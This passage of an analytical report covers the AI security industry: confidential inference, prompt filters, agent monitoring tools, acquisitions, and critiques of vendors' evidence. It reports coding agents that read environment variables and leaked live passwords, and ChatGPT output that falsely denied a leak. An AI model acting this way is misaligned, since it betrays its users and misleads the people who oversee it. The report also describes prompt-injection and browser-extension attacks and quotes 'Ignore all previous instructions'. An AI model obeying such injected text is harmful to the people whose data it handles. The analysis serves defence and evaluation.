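However, the published equations seem to let the provider learn something about the private numbers. The provider knows *B*, and every mask is a combination of *B*'s rows. In the smallest case, *B* is a single row, such as (1, 2), and every mask has the form (*s*, 2*s*). The provider can double the first number it receives and subtract the second, which cancels the mask and leaves the exact value of twice the first private number minus the second. Adding rows to *B* shrinks this leak but reveals more of the weights, so the design cannot fully protect both the private numbers and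 the weights. In the model's first layer, where the numbers depend only on the token, a few such values might be enough for the provider to look up the token. The three attacks that Huang and colleagues tried all predate Talaria, so the 1.34% is weak evidence of how well an attack designed for it would work.

In tests with up to 32 customers, Talaria started its answers sooner than the other protected designs and handled many customers better. It starts later than an unprotected service, which can process several customers' prompts together. Its threat model assumes that the provider follows the protocol. The model also excludes physical attacks and side channels, so TEE.fail would threaten the virtual machine in this design too.

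Fully encrypted computation would remove the need to trust any chip, but it is still too slow to be practical. The system mentioned earlier takes five minutes per token, so it would take about 18,000 times as long to summarise the letter as a service that answers in five seconds. These methods can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but NCC Group's reviewers estimate that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks.

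### Protected machines for hire

A hospital can already rent this hardware. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of Google Cloud machines with protected AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, along with free software that keeps prompts encrypted until they reach the TEE. The hospital could load a model with published weights and check the attestation against software it had prepared itself, so it would not have to trust a provider's choice of program. It would, however, take on most of the maintenance of running its own server. Google promises "minimal performance impact" but gives no figure.

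This does not work for the most capable models, because their developers keep the weights secret. The developer has to offer the protection, as OpenAI has begun to do in its small test of Private Inference. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out two possible designs, one using AI chips with built-in protection and the other connecting a protected processor to chips that lack it. On 13 October 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to buy Opaque Systems, a start-up whose technology runs AI on sensitive data inside such hardware. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Opaque's team will join Anthropic to strengthen security controls across its models. The agreement alone does not give Anthropic's customers a service that prevents Anthropic from reading their data.

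## What security firms sell against AI risk

Security firms sell products for risks that protected hardware does not address. Such hardware can keep a cardiologist's letter from a model provider's staff, but it does not stop a clerk from pasting the letter into her personal account, or a hidden line in the letter from misleading the assistant. A hospital can add most of these products without changing its model provider.

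Many of these firms also sell products that use AI to look for ordinary attacks, such as malware. Latio's *AI Security Market Report* (2025) treats those products as a separate category, but company announcements often don't distinguish between the two. CrowdStrike, best known for software that detects intruders on computers, says it combines "AI for cybersecurity with cybersecurity for AI". This section covers only products that protect AI systems.

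### Five kinds of product

| Product | What it inspects | What it can block | Main threat | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loss prevention | Text and files that staff send to AI tools | A prompt that contains a patient's details | Staff who use unapproved accounts | Prompts typed on private phones |
| Prompt filter | Prompts, retrieved passages and answers | Text that looks like an attack | Prompt injection and jailbreaking | An attack worded like an ordinary request |
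| Inventory of AI systems and permissions | Agents' settings, tools and access rights | Nothing by itself, but it shows administrators which rights to remove | Agents with more access than they need | Systems outside the accounts and networks it scans |
| Automated attack testing | A system's responses to simulated attacks | Nothing by itself, but a bad result can delay a launch | Flaws that an attacker would otherwise find first | New kinds of attack, and changes made after the test |
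| Identity and monitoring tools for agents | Agents' credentials and actions | One action, or the whole agent | Agents that a stranger has misled or taken over | Harm done through actions that look normal |

Data-loss prevention, which is older than chatbots, compares outgoing text with patterns or learned categories, then allows, edits or blocks it. Bonfy.AI, which the data-exchange company Kiteworks bought in September 2026, classifies sensitive data in real time across AI tools and other applications and enforces the customer's rules on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). On a hospital computer, such a product could stop the clerk from pasting the letter into her own ChatGPT account, but it would miss a photograph of the letter that she took with her phone.

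A hospital first has to know which AI tools its staff use. F5, which mainly manages and protects network traffic, bought SurePath AI in June 2026 for this purpose. F5 says SurePath redirects network traffic or analyses it separately, so nobody has to connect SurePath to each application. It looks for unapproved AI tools, sorts activity by apparent purpose and traces agents' tool calls.

Prompt filters are the most crowded part of the market. Zeltser and a colleague catalogued products by eight kinds of AI asset and six security functions. The largest group is runtime guardrails, which monitor prompts, traffic to and from models, and passages that a search adds to the prompt. These guardrails can miss an instruction that looks ordinary, as filters did in the calendar attack on Gemini.

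The product categories overlap. Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition* (2025) describes a single platform that filters prompts, looks for sensitive data in them, keeps audit logs and runs attack tests. F5 agreed to pay $180 million for it.

CalypsoAI's tests use more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and produce a risk score. The tests can find a weakness before an attacker does, but the score applies only to the system as it was when tested. If a hospital connects its assistant to its mailboxes a week later, the same prompt injection could expose far more data, and the old score would not reflect the added risk.

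An inventory would show the new connection. Zenity, a start-up in Tel Aviv, sells one that lists an organisation's agents with their settings, their tools and the data they process. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can change a database although it only needs to read it. At the hospital, the equivalent might be a summarising tool that somebody once allowed to send e-mail.

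Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told the Israeli newspaper Globes in 2025 that one global customer had more than 20 times as many agents as it had thought. According to Globes' *אקזיט סייבר*, Zenity found over 80,000 weaknesses there, and two employees fixed more than 90% of them in three months. That is roughly 550 fixes per person per working day, so they must have corrected most of them in bulk, perhaps by changing a few shared settings. The example is good evidence that organisations lose track of their agents, but the count of 80,000 is a much weaker guide to how much danger the customer was in.

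### Permission and intent

Identity tools give each agent its own credentials and limit what it can access with them. They can confirm that the hospital's assistant is sending an e-mail and is allowed to do so, but they cannot detect whether the recipient's address came from a hidden line in a letter. F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, said that "having permission is not the same as having the right intent" in the company's announcement of the Zenity deal.

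Zenity tries to fill this gap by learning how each agent normally behaves. Administrators can also describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, which a built-in AI assistant turns into rules. The software checks every action against these rules. If an action breaks one, the software blocks the action or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is. F5 argues that a product needs both knowledge of an agent's purpose and control over its actions, because without control it can only raise an alert, and without that knowledge it can block legitimate work.

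The term "intent" overstates what the software detects. It infers an agent's purpose from its settings and past behaviour. It might flag an e-mail to an address that the assistant has never used, which would catch an attacker's address but also that of a family doctor who opened a practice last month. Stopping both e-mails would give the clerk one more request to approve by hand, while letting both through would not stop the attacker.

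All five kinds of product work mainly on the customer's side of the trust boundary. They would not have detected the intruders Dragos caught at three hosting companies, or the resellers that read prompts in their logs.

### Another company that reads the letter

A filter has to read a letter to check it, so if the filter runs in the security firm's cloud, that firm can also see the patient's diagnosis. Even if a hospital has negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) with its model provider, copies of its prompts may remain in the security firm's audit log.

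The copies may also be unusually sensitive. As an invented example, suppose the hospital summarises 100 letters a day, and a data-loss product flags 5% of them and keeps the flagged text for a year. The product would hold about 1,800 letters, all flagged because they contained private details. Any product that stores what it flags has this problem.

CrowdStrike says in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that its system combines customer data, including "AI interactions", with records of attacks, and that it uses the resulting intelligence to train its own models. The report does not specify whether these interactions include the full text of prompts. In the section on risks, CrowdStrike warns that a break-in, a wrong setting or a malfunction could expose customers' data to attackers or to other customers.

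A hospital can avoid much of this by running the product on its own machines. F5 offers its platform for private data centres and for networks with no outside connection. If the product runs on the vendor's machines, the hospital should ask whether the vendor stores whole prompts or only the category of each alert, and whether it trains on either. Zenity logs the reasoning steps that led an agent to break a rule, which helps an administrator find the cause but may also preserve part of the patient's letter.

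A security vendor's use of data and its terms can change when another company buys it. *F5 To Acquire Zenity For Around $700 Mln; Raises FY27 Revenue Outlook* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that F5 plans to feed data from the network traffic it protects into Zenity's behavioural models. A customer that chose Zenity as a small specialist may soon depend on F5's terms.

### The deals of late 2026

Many customers will see their security vendor change owners. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 cybersecurity deals in October. In the largest, Proofpoint, which is best known for e-mail security, agreed to buy Varonis, the firm that found the Reprompt and SearchLeak flaws in Microsoft's assistants. In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy two AI security specialists and then Zscaler, a much larger cloud-security company. F5 announced the Zenity deal on 3 December.

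The table lists deals that the companies have agreed but not completed. The prices for Fiddler AI and Dreadnode come from press reports.

| Buyer and target | Price | Expected completion | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint and Varonis | $6.3 billion in cash | First half of 2027 | One platform for access controls and data-loss prevention as customers adopt AI |
| CrowdStrike and Fiddler AI | $400 million | By the end of January 2027 | Evaluating agents before launch, then monitoring and explaining what they do |
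| CrowdStrike and Dreadnode | $95 million | By the end of January 2027 | Continuous attack tests of models, applications and agents |
| F5 and Zenity | About $700 million | By the end of March 2027 | Extending protection from users and models to agents |
| Palo Alto Networks and Applied Compute | $4.5 billion in shares | By the end of April 2027 | Training and running open-weight models with security built in |
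| CrowdStrike and Zscaler | $43.9 billion in shares | August 2027 to January 2028 | Wider network security, protection of AI systems, and access to Zscaler's customers |

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, the cloud-security firm whose decoys recorded attacks on AI gateways. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, also completed its $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, which manages identities and access rights.

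The large prices mostly reflect business other than AI security. Varonis built its business on controlling who can open a company's files, long before anyone connected a language model to them. Proofpoint's stated reason is still plausible, because finding files that somebody shared too widely becomes more useful when a company uses workplace assistants.

The Zscaler deal has even broader aims. TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa* reports that CrowdStrike expects the acquisition to add about $1 billion in annual revenue within 30 months of completion and to save $500 million a year. Protecting AI systems is one of several reasons CrowdStrike gives for the deal, along with the roughly 8,000 Zscaler customers that do not yet use CrowdStrike's services. The acquisition would be the largest ever in cybersecurity and still needs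 approval from regulators and shareholders.

Reports differ on how much F5 is paying for Zenity. F5 puts the price at about $700 million plus shares to retain employees, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. The retention shares may explain most of the difference, but not the extra $50 million in cash. Either price is well above the $500 million at which investors valued Zenity in August.

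F5's shares rose 17% on the day of the announcement, according to Globes, after falling 33% when the company published its quarterly results the month before. Globes attributes part of the rise to hopes that another F5 product might help with newly urgent worries about encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of Zenity. F5 expects the purchase to reduce its profit margins at first, and it cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the year by 4.1%.

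### What customers actually pay

A deal price mostly reflects what the buyer hopes to earn later. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, is a better measure of what customers buy now, but few companies publish it for AI security alone.

Palo Alto Networks sells an AI security platform called Prisma AIRS. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, says the platform has reached nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 1,000 customers five quarters after its launch, and calls it the fastest-growing product in the company's history (Alspach, 2026, *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*).

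That growth starts from a small base. Prisma AIRS makes up about 1.7% of the $9.73 billion in recurring revenue that Palo Alto Networks (2026) reports from all its newer security products. The company's share price depends on much more than this product. CTech reported in September that the shares had fallen after quarterly results but were still up 83% since the start of the year, which valued the company at roughly $267 billion.

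Other firms' figures are harder to interpret. Palo Alto Networks' identity business grew by 23% in a year, and Arora credits agents with much of the demand, but the company does not report subscriptions for agents and employees separately. MarketBeat's *SentinelOne Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that AI security is the fastest-growing product at SentinelOne, another large security company, with recurring revenue that has at least doubled in a year. SentinelOne does not publish the amount, so the growth may have started from a very small base.

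Globes estimates Zenity's annual revenue at $20 million to $30 million. Even at the lower of the two reported prices, F5 would pay 23 to 35 times that revenue. CrowdStrike is offering about 12 times Zscaler's annual recurring revenue, which Zscaler (2026) put at $3.5 billion in the spring. F5 expects Zenity to add about $20 million to its revenue in the financial year ending in September 2027. F5 would own Zenity for six to nine months of that year, which implies an annual rate of roughly $27 million to $40 million.

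According to the available figures, demand is growing fast, but sales total hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than the tens of billions that headlines about acquisitions might suggest. Undisclosed sales at other companies could raise the total considerably.

### Will this remain a separate market?

The research firm Gartner argued for a separate market for AI security products in a 2025 guide that Help Net Security quotes. It advised companies to stay independent of any single model developer or hosting provider because prices and products change quickly. A hospital that uses Microsoft's assistant for e-mail and another company's model for medical letters may well want one set of rules for both.

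Zeltser finds that whether an AI security product belongs to an existing market or a new one depends on what it protects. Firms that already checked code now also check code written by AI, and firms that already protected data and cloud machines now also protect training data and the machines that run models. Prompts in use, the models themselves, the software that coordinates agents, and agents' identities have less in common with anything older, and a new market has formed around each of them. Both established companies and start-ups sell in these new markets.

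Jonathan Care, lead analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects larger platforms to absorb much of the AI security market. In Zorz's *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026), he compares it with the early fraud prevention market, which he helped define at Gartner. Vendors first sold separate tools to recognise a customer's device, apply rules or analyse behaviour. These tools became a market when buyers wanted to combine their signals and decide about each payment as it happened.

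Care thinks the lasting product for agents will work in a similar way, deciding in real time what an agent may do based partly on whom it is acting for. He expects several other products to become features of cloud-security, data-security or software-development platforms. These include scanners for model files, lists of the components in an AI system, and most tools that check AI systems' settings. He thinks stand-alone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time" because gateways and the model providers' own safeguards will take it over.

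KuppingerCole's *Securing and Governing AI* puts more weight on the need for new controls. It argues that existing kinds of security product will survive, but that extending them to AI will not be enough because some controls have to operate close to the exchange between user and model. This is compatible with Care's forecast, since a hospital may need a new kind of control and still buy it from a company that already sells it other security products.

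AI developers could also do the work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic already alert business customers to misuse and train their models to resist injected instructions. They and their competitors have begun to buy security companies. Anthropic has agreed to buy Opaque, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the AI developer Cohere plans to buy AISLE, whose systems find and fix unknown flaws in software.

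Arora gives a technical reason why outsiders may struggle to supervise a model. He was explaining to analysts why Palo Alto Networks wants to buy Applied Compute, which trains models. After this year's incidents with rogue agents, he concluded that whoever trains a model for a business application should train a second model to supervise it. "I cannot go in and intercept and understand somebody else's application," he said, because he did not train it and does not know how it should behave.

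If Arora is right, his argument helps OpenAI and Anthropic more than it helps him, since they train the models that most businesses use. It also counts against every product that monitors other companies' agents. But he overstates it, because a rule that the hospital's assistant may e-mail only doctors in the directory works without knowing how the model was trained, as CaMeL's policies show. Knowledge of the model matters more for subtler judgements, such as whether an unusual search in the patient files serves the clerk's request.

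As security providers, AI developers have an interest in reporting that their own models behave well, and one developer's tool may not cover a rival's agents. They seem most likely to take over prompt filtering for their own models and least likely to take over managing permissions across many vendors' agents. This is close to Care's division, and the recent deals also fit it, since CrowdStrike and F5 both plan to build what they are buying into existing platforms. A hospital that buys a stand-alone prompt filter today should probably avoid a long contract.

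### What the firms tell investors

Security firms present AI to investors as a danger to their customers and therefore a reason to expect growth. In its annual report for the 2025 financial year, Palo Alto Networks writes that AI introduces "a new, vast, and complex attack surface", and offers Prisma AIRS as its response. In the company's results for the spring of 2026, Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, said that Zscaler's design had "never been more essential" against threats from the most advanced models and from compromised agents. A week later, CrowdStrike (2026) called itself "AI security infrastructure".

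AI also threatens the firms' own business. CrowdStrike warns in its annual report that "our competitors may more successfully incorporate AI into their products" or get better access to the technology. It adds that generative AI helps less skilled attackers move faster. It also says that no product, including its own, can stop every attack, and that a missed attack would damage its reputation.

These statements are compatible, because a technology can increase the demand for security and also help a rival meet it. US companies have to tell investors about significant risks, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a company that warns of a risk in its annual report does not necessarily expect it to happen.

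CrowdStrike warns that it could become harder to win customers and expand sales if cyberattacks "were to decline, or be perceived to decline". The warning isn't specific to AI, but it applies to all of these products. The company's income therefore depends partly on how much danger its customers believe they face, and much of what they believe comes from research that security firms publish.

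## How far the security industry's evidence can be trusted

Security firms earn more when hospitals worry about AI, so they have a reason to exaggerate. But they also find real faults that others miss. Microsoft fixed Reprompt because Varonis reported it, and three hosting companies learned from Dragos that intruders were copying their customers' prompts. Few hospitals have the skill or access to make such discoveries, so they can't ignore these firms' research.

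A firm can also mislead through its choice of subject, even if everything it says is true. Forrester's *Harness up for our Black Hat 2026 recap* reports that AI and new marketing budgets crowded out familiar risks, such as browser and mobile security, at one of the industry's main conferences.

### Four kinds of evidence

Industry reports often mix different kinds of evidence. A firm might show that an attack works, then quote a survey of worried managers, and leave readers thinking the attack is common.

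| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What would confirm it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated flaw | An attack works on a particular product | A fix by the vendor, or another team repeating the attack | Whether anyone has used it on a victim |
| Controlled measurement | How often an attack or defence works under set conditions | Similar results from another team using the same data | Results on other data, or against attackers who adapt |
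| Count of attack traffic | How many requests reached certain machines | Similar counts from somebody else's machines | How many organisations lost data |
| Survey of customers or managers | What they believe or are willing to report | Logs, bills or breach notices | Anything they don't know |

GreyNoise's decoy-server sessions, for example, are a count of attack traffic.

Four questions help in judging any evidence: whether others can reproduce it, whether the affected party confirmed it, whether the total behind a count or percentage is known, and whether the author sells the remedy.

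The company affected also has interests, so its admissions are more credible than its denials. MiniMax had nothing to gain by admitting that it stored and opened customers' links. Microsoft avoids an expensive repair if Hagenah's attack on Recall does not count as a vulnerability. A vendor that sells the remedy may still be right about a threat, but readers should check whether its evidence shows that the attack will happen to them or only that it can.

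### LayerX's browser extension

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function, such as spell checking, to a browser. Aviad Gispan, a researcher at the browser-security company LayerX, showed that an extension can type into an AI assistant's prompt box and read the answer. This is possible because the box is part of the page's document object model (DOM), the structure through which scripts read and change a web page.

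In one demonstration, the extension sent ChatGPT a question, forwarded the answer to an outside server and hid what it had done. In another, it used the Gemini panel in Google Workspace, even after the user had closed it. Gemini can search all the e-mails and files the user can open, including those colleagues have shared. A malicious extension could already read a letter on the clerk's screen, but with Gemini it could search for every letter that mentions HIV.

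The demonstration is convincing. Any competent programmer can try it, and Gispan points to extensions in Chrome's store that already read and write prompts for legitimate purposes. LayerX reported the problem to Google, but Gispan's post doesn't include a reply from the company.

Gispan's claims about how many people are at risk are weaker. The post says that any extension can carry out the attack without special permissions, but elsewhere limits it to extensions with scripting access to the page. The narrower claim is right, because an extension that runs only on a shopping site cannot reach ChatGPT. Browsers also normally warn users when an extension asks for access to a site.

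LayerX also reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. At that rate, 990 people in a hospital with 1,000 staff would have an extension. If one in 1,000 staff had a malicious extension (an invented rate), one person would be in danger. To judge its risk, the hospital needs to know how many staff have malicious extensions, but LayerX's figures only cover how many have extensions of any kind.

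Gispan recommends software that inspects behaviour inside the browser, which is the kind of product LayerX sells. Akamai has since bought LayerX and now hosts the post. A hospital could start with a cheaper measure, such as letting staff install only approved extensions, although an attacker might still take over one of those.

### NordLayer's leaking agents

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) repeats NordLayer's account of agents that mishandled passwords. In that account, a coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and leaked live passwords. The article also reports that an assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after reading whole configuration files in ten sessions.

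These events are plausible, but NordLayer is the only source for them. The model's confession adds little support, because ChatGPT's output falsely denied a leak in Check Point's demonstration, and a model could just as easily generate a false confession. Network logs would be much better evidence. They would also show where the "leaked" data went, which matters because a password that reaches the model's provider is a smaller problem than one that reaches a thief.

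Two incidents would be alarming among 100 agents but reassuring among a million, so they also can't show how common the problem is without the total number of agents. NordLayer sells a remedy, AI Scout, which can warn about, edit or block sensitive prompts, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*.

| Finding | Can others repeat it? | Did the affected party confirm it? | Is the denominator known? | Does the author sell the remedy? |
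|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX's extension | Yes | No published reply from Google | No count of malicious extensions | Yes |
| NordLayer's incidents | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dragos's planted secrets | Yes, with new secrets | Partly | Prompts yes, hosts no | It sells industrial cybersecurity |
| Varonis's Reprompt | Not since the fix | Yes, Microsoft patched it | Not needed for a single flaw | Yes |

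Others can check a security firm's claim when it rests on public data. When a programmer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file in 103,617 code repositories. About 1.9% of the repositories exposed secrets, including the owner's password for a medical-records database. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent such leaks. Anyone can repeat the search, but the 1.9% applies only to projects that published the file, not to everyone who uses Claude Code.

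Even a careful count of exposed secrets can overstate the danger. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, counted 24,008 in public settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) but verified only 2,117 (9%) as valid.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk products.

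The paper attributes 2,272 of 2,811 incidents, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. The 2,272 figure is the sum of all the attacks it lists for eight groups in 2024, so attacks are classified by the group behind them rather than by whether each one used AI. If a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks that year would count as AI-driven.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. For four of the eight groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the paper's list cites advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that none of those advisories mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the list cites an article whose title predicts that the group will use AI in 2025.

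The denominator is wrong as well. The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware incidents in 2023 and 2024. But it is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in another of the paper's tables, which are the same eight plus Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199):

2,272 / (2,272 + 340 + 199) = 80.83%

The well-known percentage is the share of ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. The heading of that table calls all ten groups "AI associated", and counting all ten would have made the percentage 100%.

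The trade press had repeated the figure for weeks before specialists criticized it. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after criticism from the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

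Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that companies that respond to attacks still traced them to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That was in 2025, and attackers have used AI more since then, including the intruder Dragos followed. The shelved study's number is unsupported, but that does not show that criminals avoid AI.

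The industry's statistics still often depend on how companies label attackers. SecureIQLab (2026), a company that tests security products, cites a CrowdStrike finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in a year. The figure may be accurate, but it does not measure how many attacks used AI, and it could rise simply because CrowdStrike applied the label to more groups.

### Do the products work?

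A hospital choosing a prompt filter needs to know both how many attacks the filter catches and how often it flags harmless texts. Neither figure is much use alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything catches every attack.

F5 advertises that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attack prompts (98.36%) in an evaluation by SecureIQLab. An outside test is better evidence than one F5 ran itself. But the score combines ten categories, and the ones F5 highlights as strongest, toxic output and harmful content, matter less to a hospital than data theft. The score also covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many ordinary letters the product would block.

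Two independent groups have tested free detectors, with much lower results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, recorded what an agent's tools return in the AgentDojo test and in a simulated shop and airline, planted instructions in some of the outputs, and ran 15 detectors on them. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, hid instructions in legal contracts and tested 11. Both studies measured how many attacks each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless texts. They also measured false alarms at the makers' default settings. These are the results for five detectors that appear in both:

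| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, shop and airline | Attacks caught, public contracts | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 31.5% | 0% | 11.8% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 31.3% | 29.5% | 12.0% |
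| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 2.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |

No detector did well on all three. Liu found that detectors work on texts that resemble their training data. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, another public test, after its developers trained it on more than 1,000 examples from that test. In an ordinary banking task, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score.

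False alarms also add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs each, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. ProtectAI v2's 30.1% false-alarm rate would therefore have stopped 69.1% of tasks in which nothing was wrong.

Legal language triggered false alarms in some detectors. ProtectAI v2 reacted to "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" almost as strongly as to "Ignore all previous instructions", and two other detectors flagged all 510 public contracts. Heimann and colleagues also wrote five simple text patterns, which caught 22.2% of attacks with almost no false alarms. No detector both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Medical letters also contain many instructions, such as "please arrange a scan", so a hospital should test a filter on a few hundred of its own old letters before buying it.

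Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model, did far better as a filter. It flagged none of the harmless contracts and ranked every altered contract above its original. When a cheaper model checked the contracts first and Opus reviewed only those it flagged, the pair caught 90% of attacks at less than a sixth of the cost. But Heimann and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the instructions for Claude, and used only nine attack templates for this comparison. They work for Ivo AI, which sells AI contract review, and 683 of their contracts are private, so others can repeat the test only on the public ones.

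The two studies give reason to doubt that a high score on one set of texts will carry over to another. They don't contradict F5's figure, because neither tested closed commercial products. Both used fixed attacks, so attackers who adapt would probably succeed more often.

Tests of commercial products can also be too easy to show which products are best. SecureIQLab tested 12 services that protect websites and APIs. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection and the worst scored 35%, so the test can identify weak products but cannot rank the top nine. The 12 services averaged 96% for avoiding false alarms.

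Earlier comparisons found similar trade-offs. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested three free tools. LLM Guard caught every attack but raised the most false alarms, while Vigil raised none but missed some attacks. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues compared products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others with one from their employer, Enkrypt AI. Even if they were scrupulous, a firm that designs a test of its own product against competitors' can favour itself without meaning to.

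Testing companies also have commercial interests. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) argued in March that vendors' claims had until then rested on self-reported testing, which is also an argument for buying SecureIQLab's services. To its credit, the company's test plan included eight checks for false alarms. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in a testing-standards body's register, shows that SecureIQLab published the plan before testing began, which makes it harder to change the rules to suit a result. According to Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, NSS Labs, another testing company, wrote its paper on how to test guardrails with support from F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails.

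### What official breach figures record

Regulators' statistics are hard to use as a check on vendors' surveys, even though regulators don't sell filters, because breach reports mainly cover what data an organisation lost and how many people the loss affected. EU data-protection law requires organisations to describe the nature of a breach, its likely consequences and their response, but not to report whether a language model was involved. The US health department's public list has long sorted medical breaches by type, such as hacking or theft, and by where the data was, such as e-mail or a server.

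If a hidden instruction made a hospital clerk's AI assistant e-mail 200 patients' letters to a stranger, the hospital could truthfully report it as an unauthorised disclosure affecting 200 people. In the totals, this would look the same as a misaddressed e-mail, so such totals can't be used to confirm or refute what vendors say about AI.

Vendors' numbers are largely unchecked. TechRadar reports that NordLayer's case for AI Scout includes an IBM estimate that breaches involving unapproved AI tools add $400,000 to an average cost of $4.99 million, or about 8%. This doesn't show that the tools caused the extra cost, because companies that lose track of AI tools may also be slow to notice intruders. Higgins reports in IT Brew that the head of the security company CYGNVS described a "massive increase" in attacks in 2026, but gives no figure.

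Official bodies can also republish industry figures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) records a report that 29 million secrets leaked in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and that code written with AI leaked them at twice the usual rate. The entry classes this as an AI incident and labels the explanation as AI-generated. The entry is evidence that someone published the figures, but it is not an independent measurement of them.

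Regulators could make their statistics more useful by asking on the breach form whether a language model or agent handled the data. The answers would still cover only breaches the organisation noticed, so they would probably miss a theft like EchoLeak.
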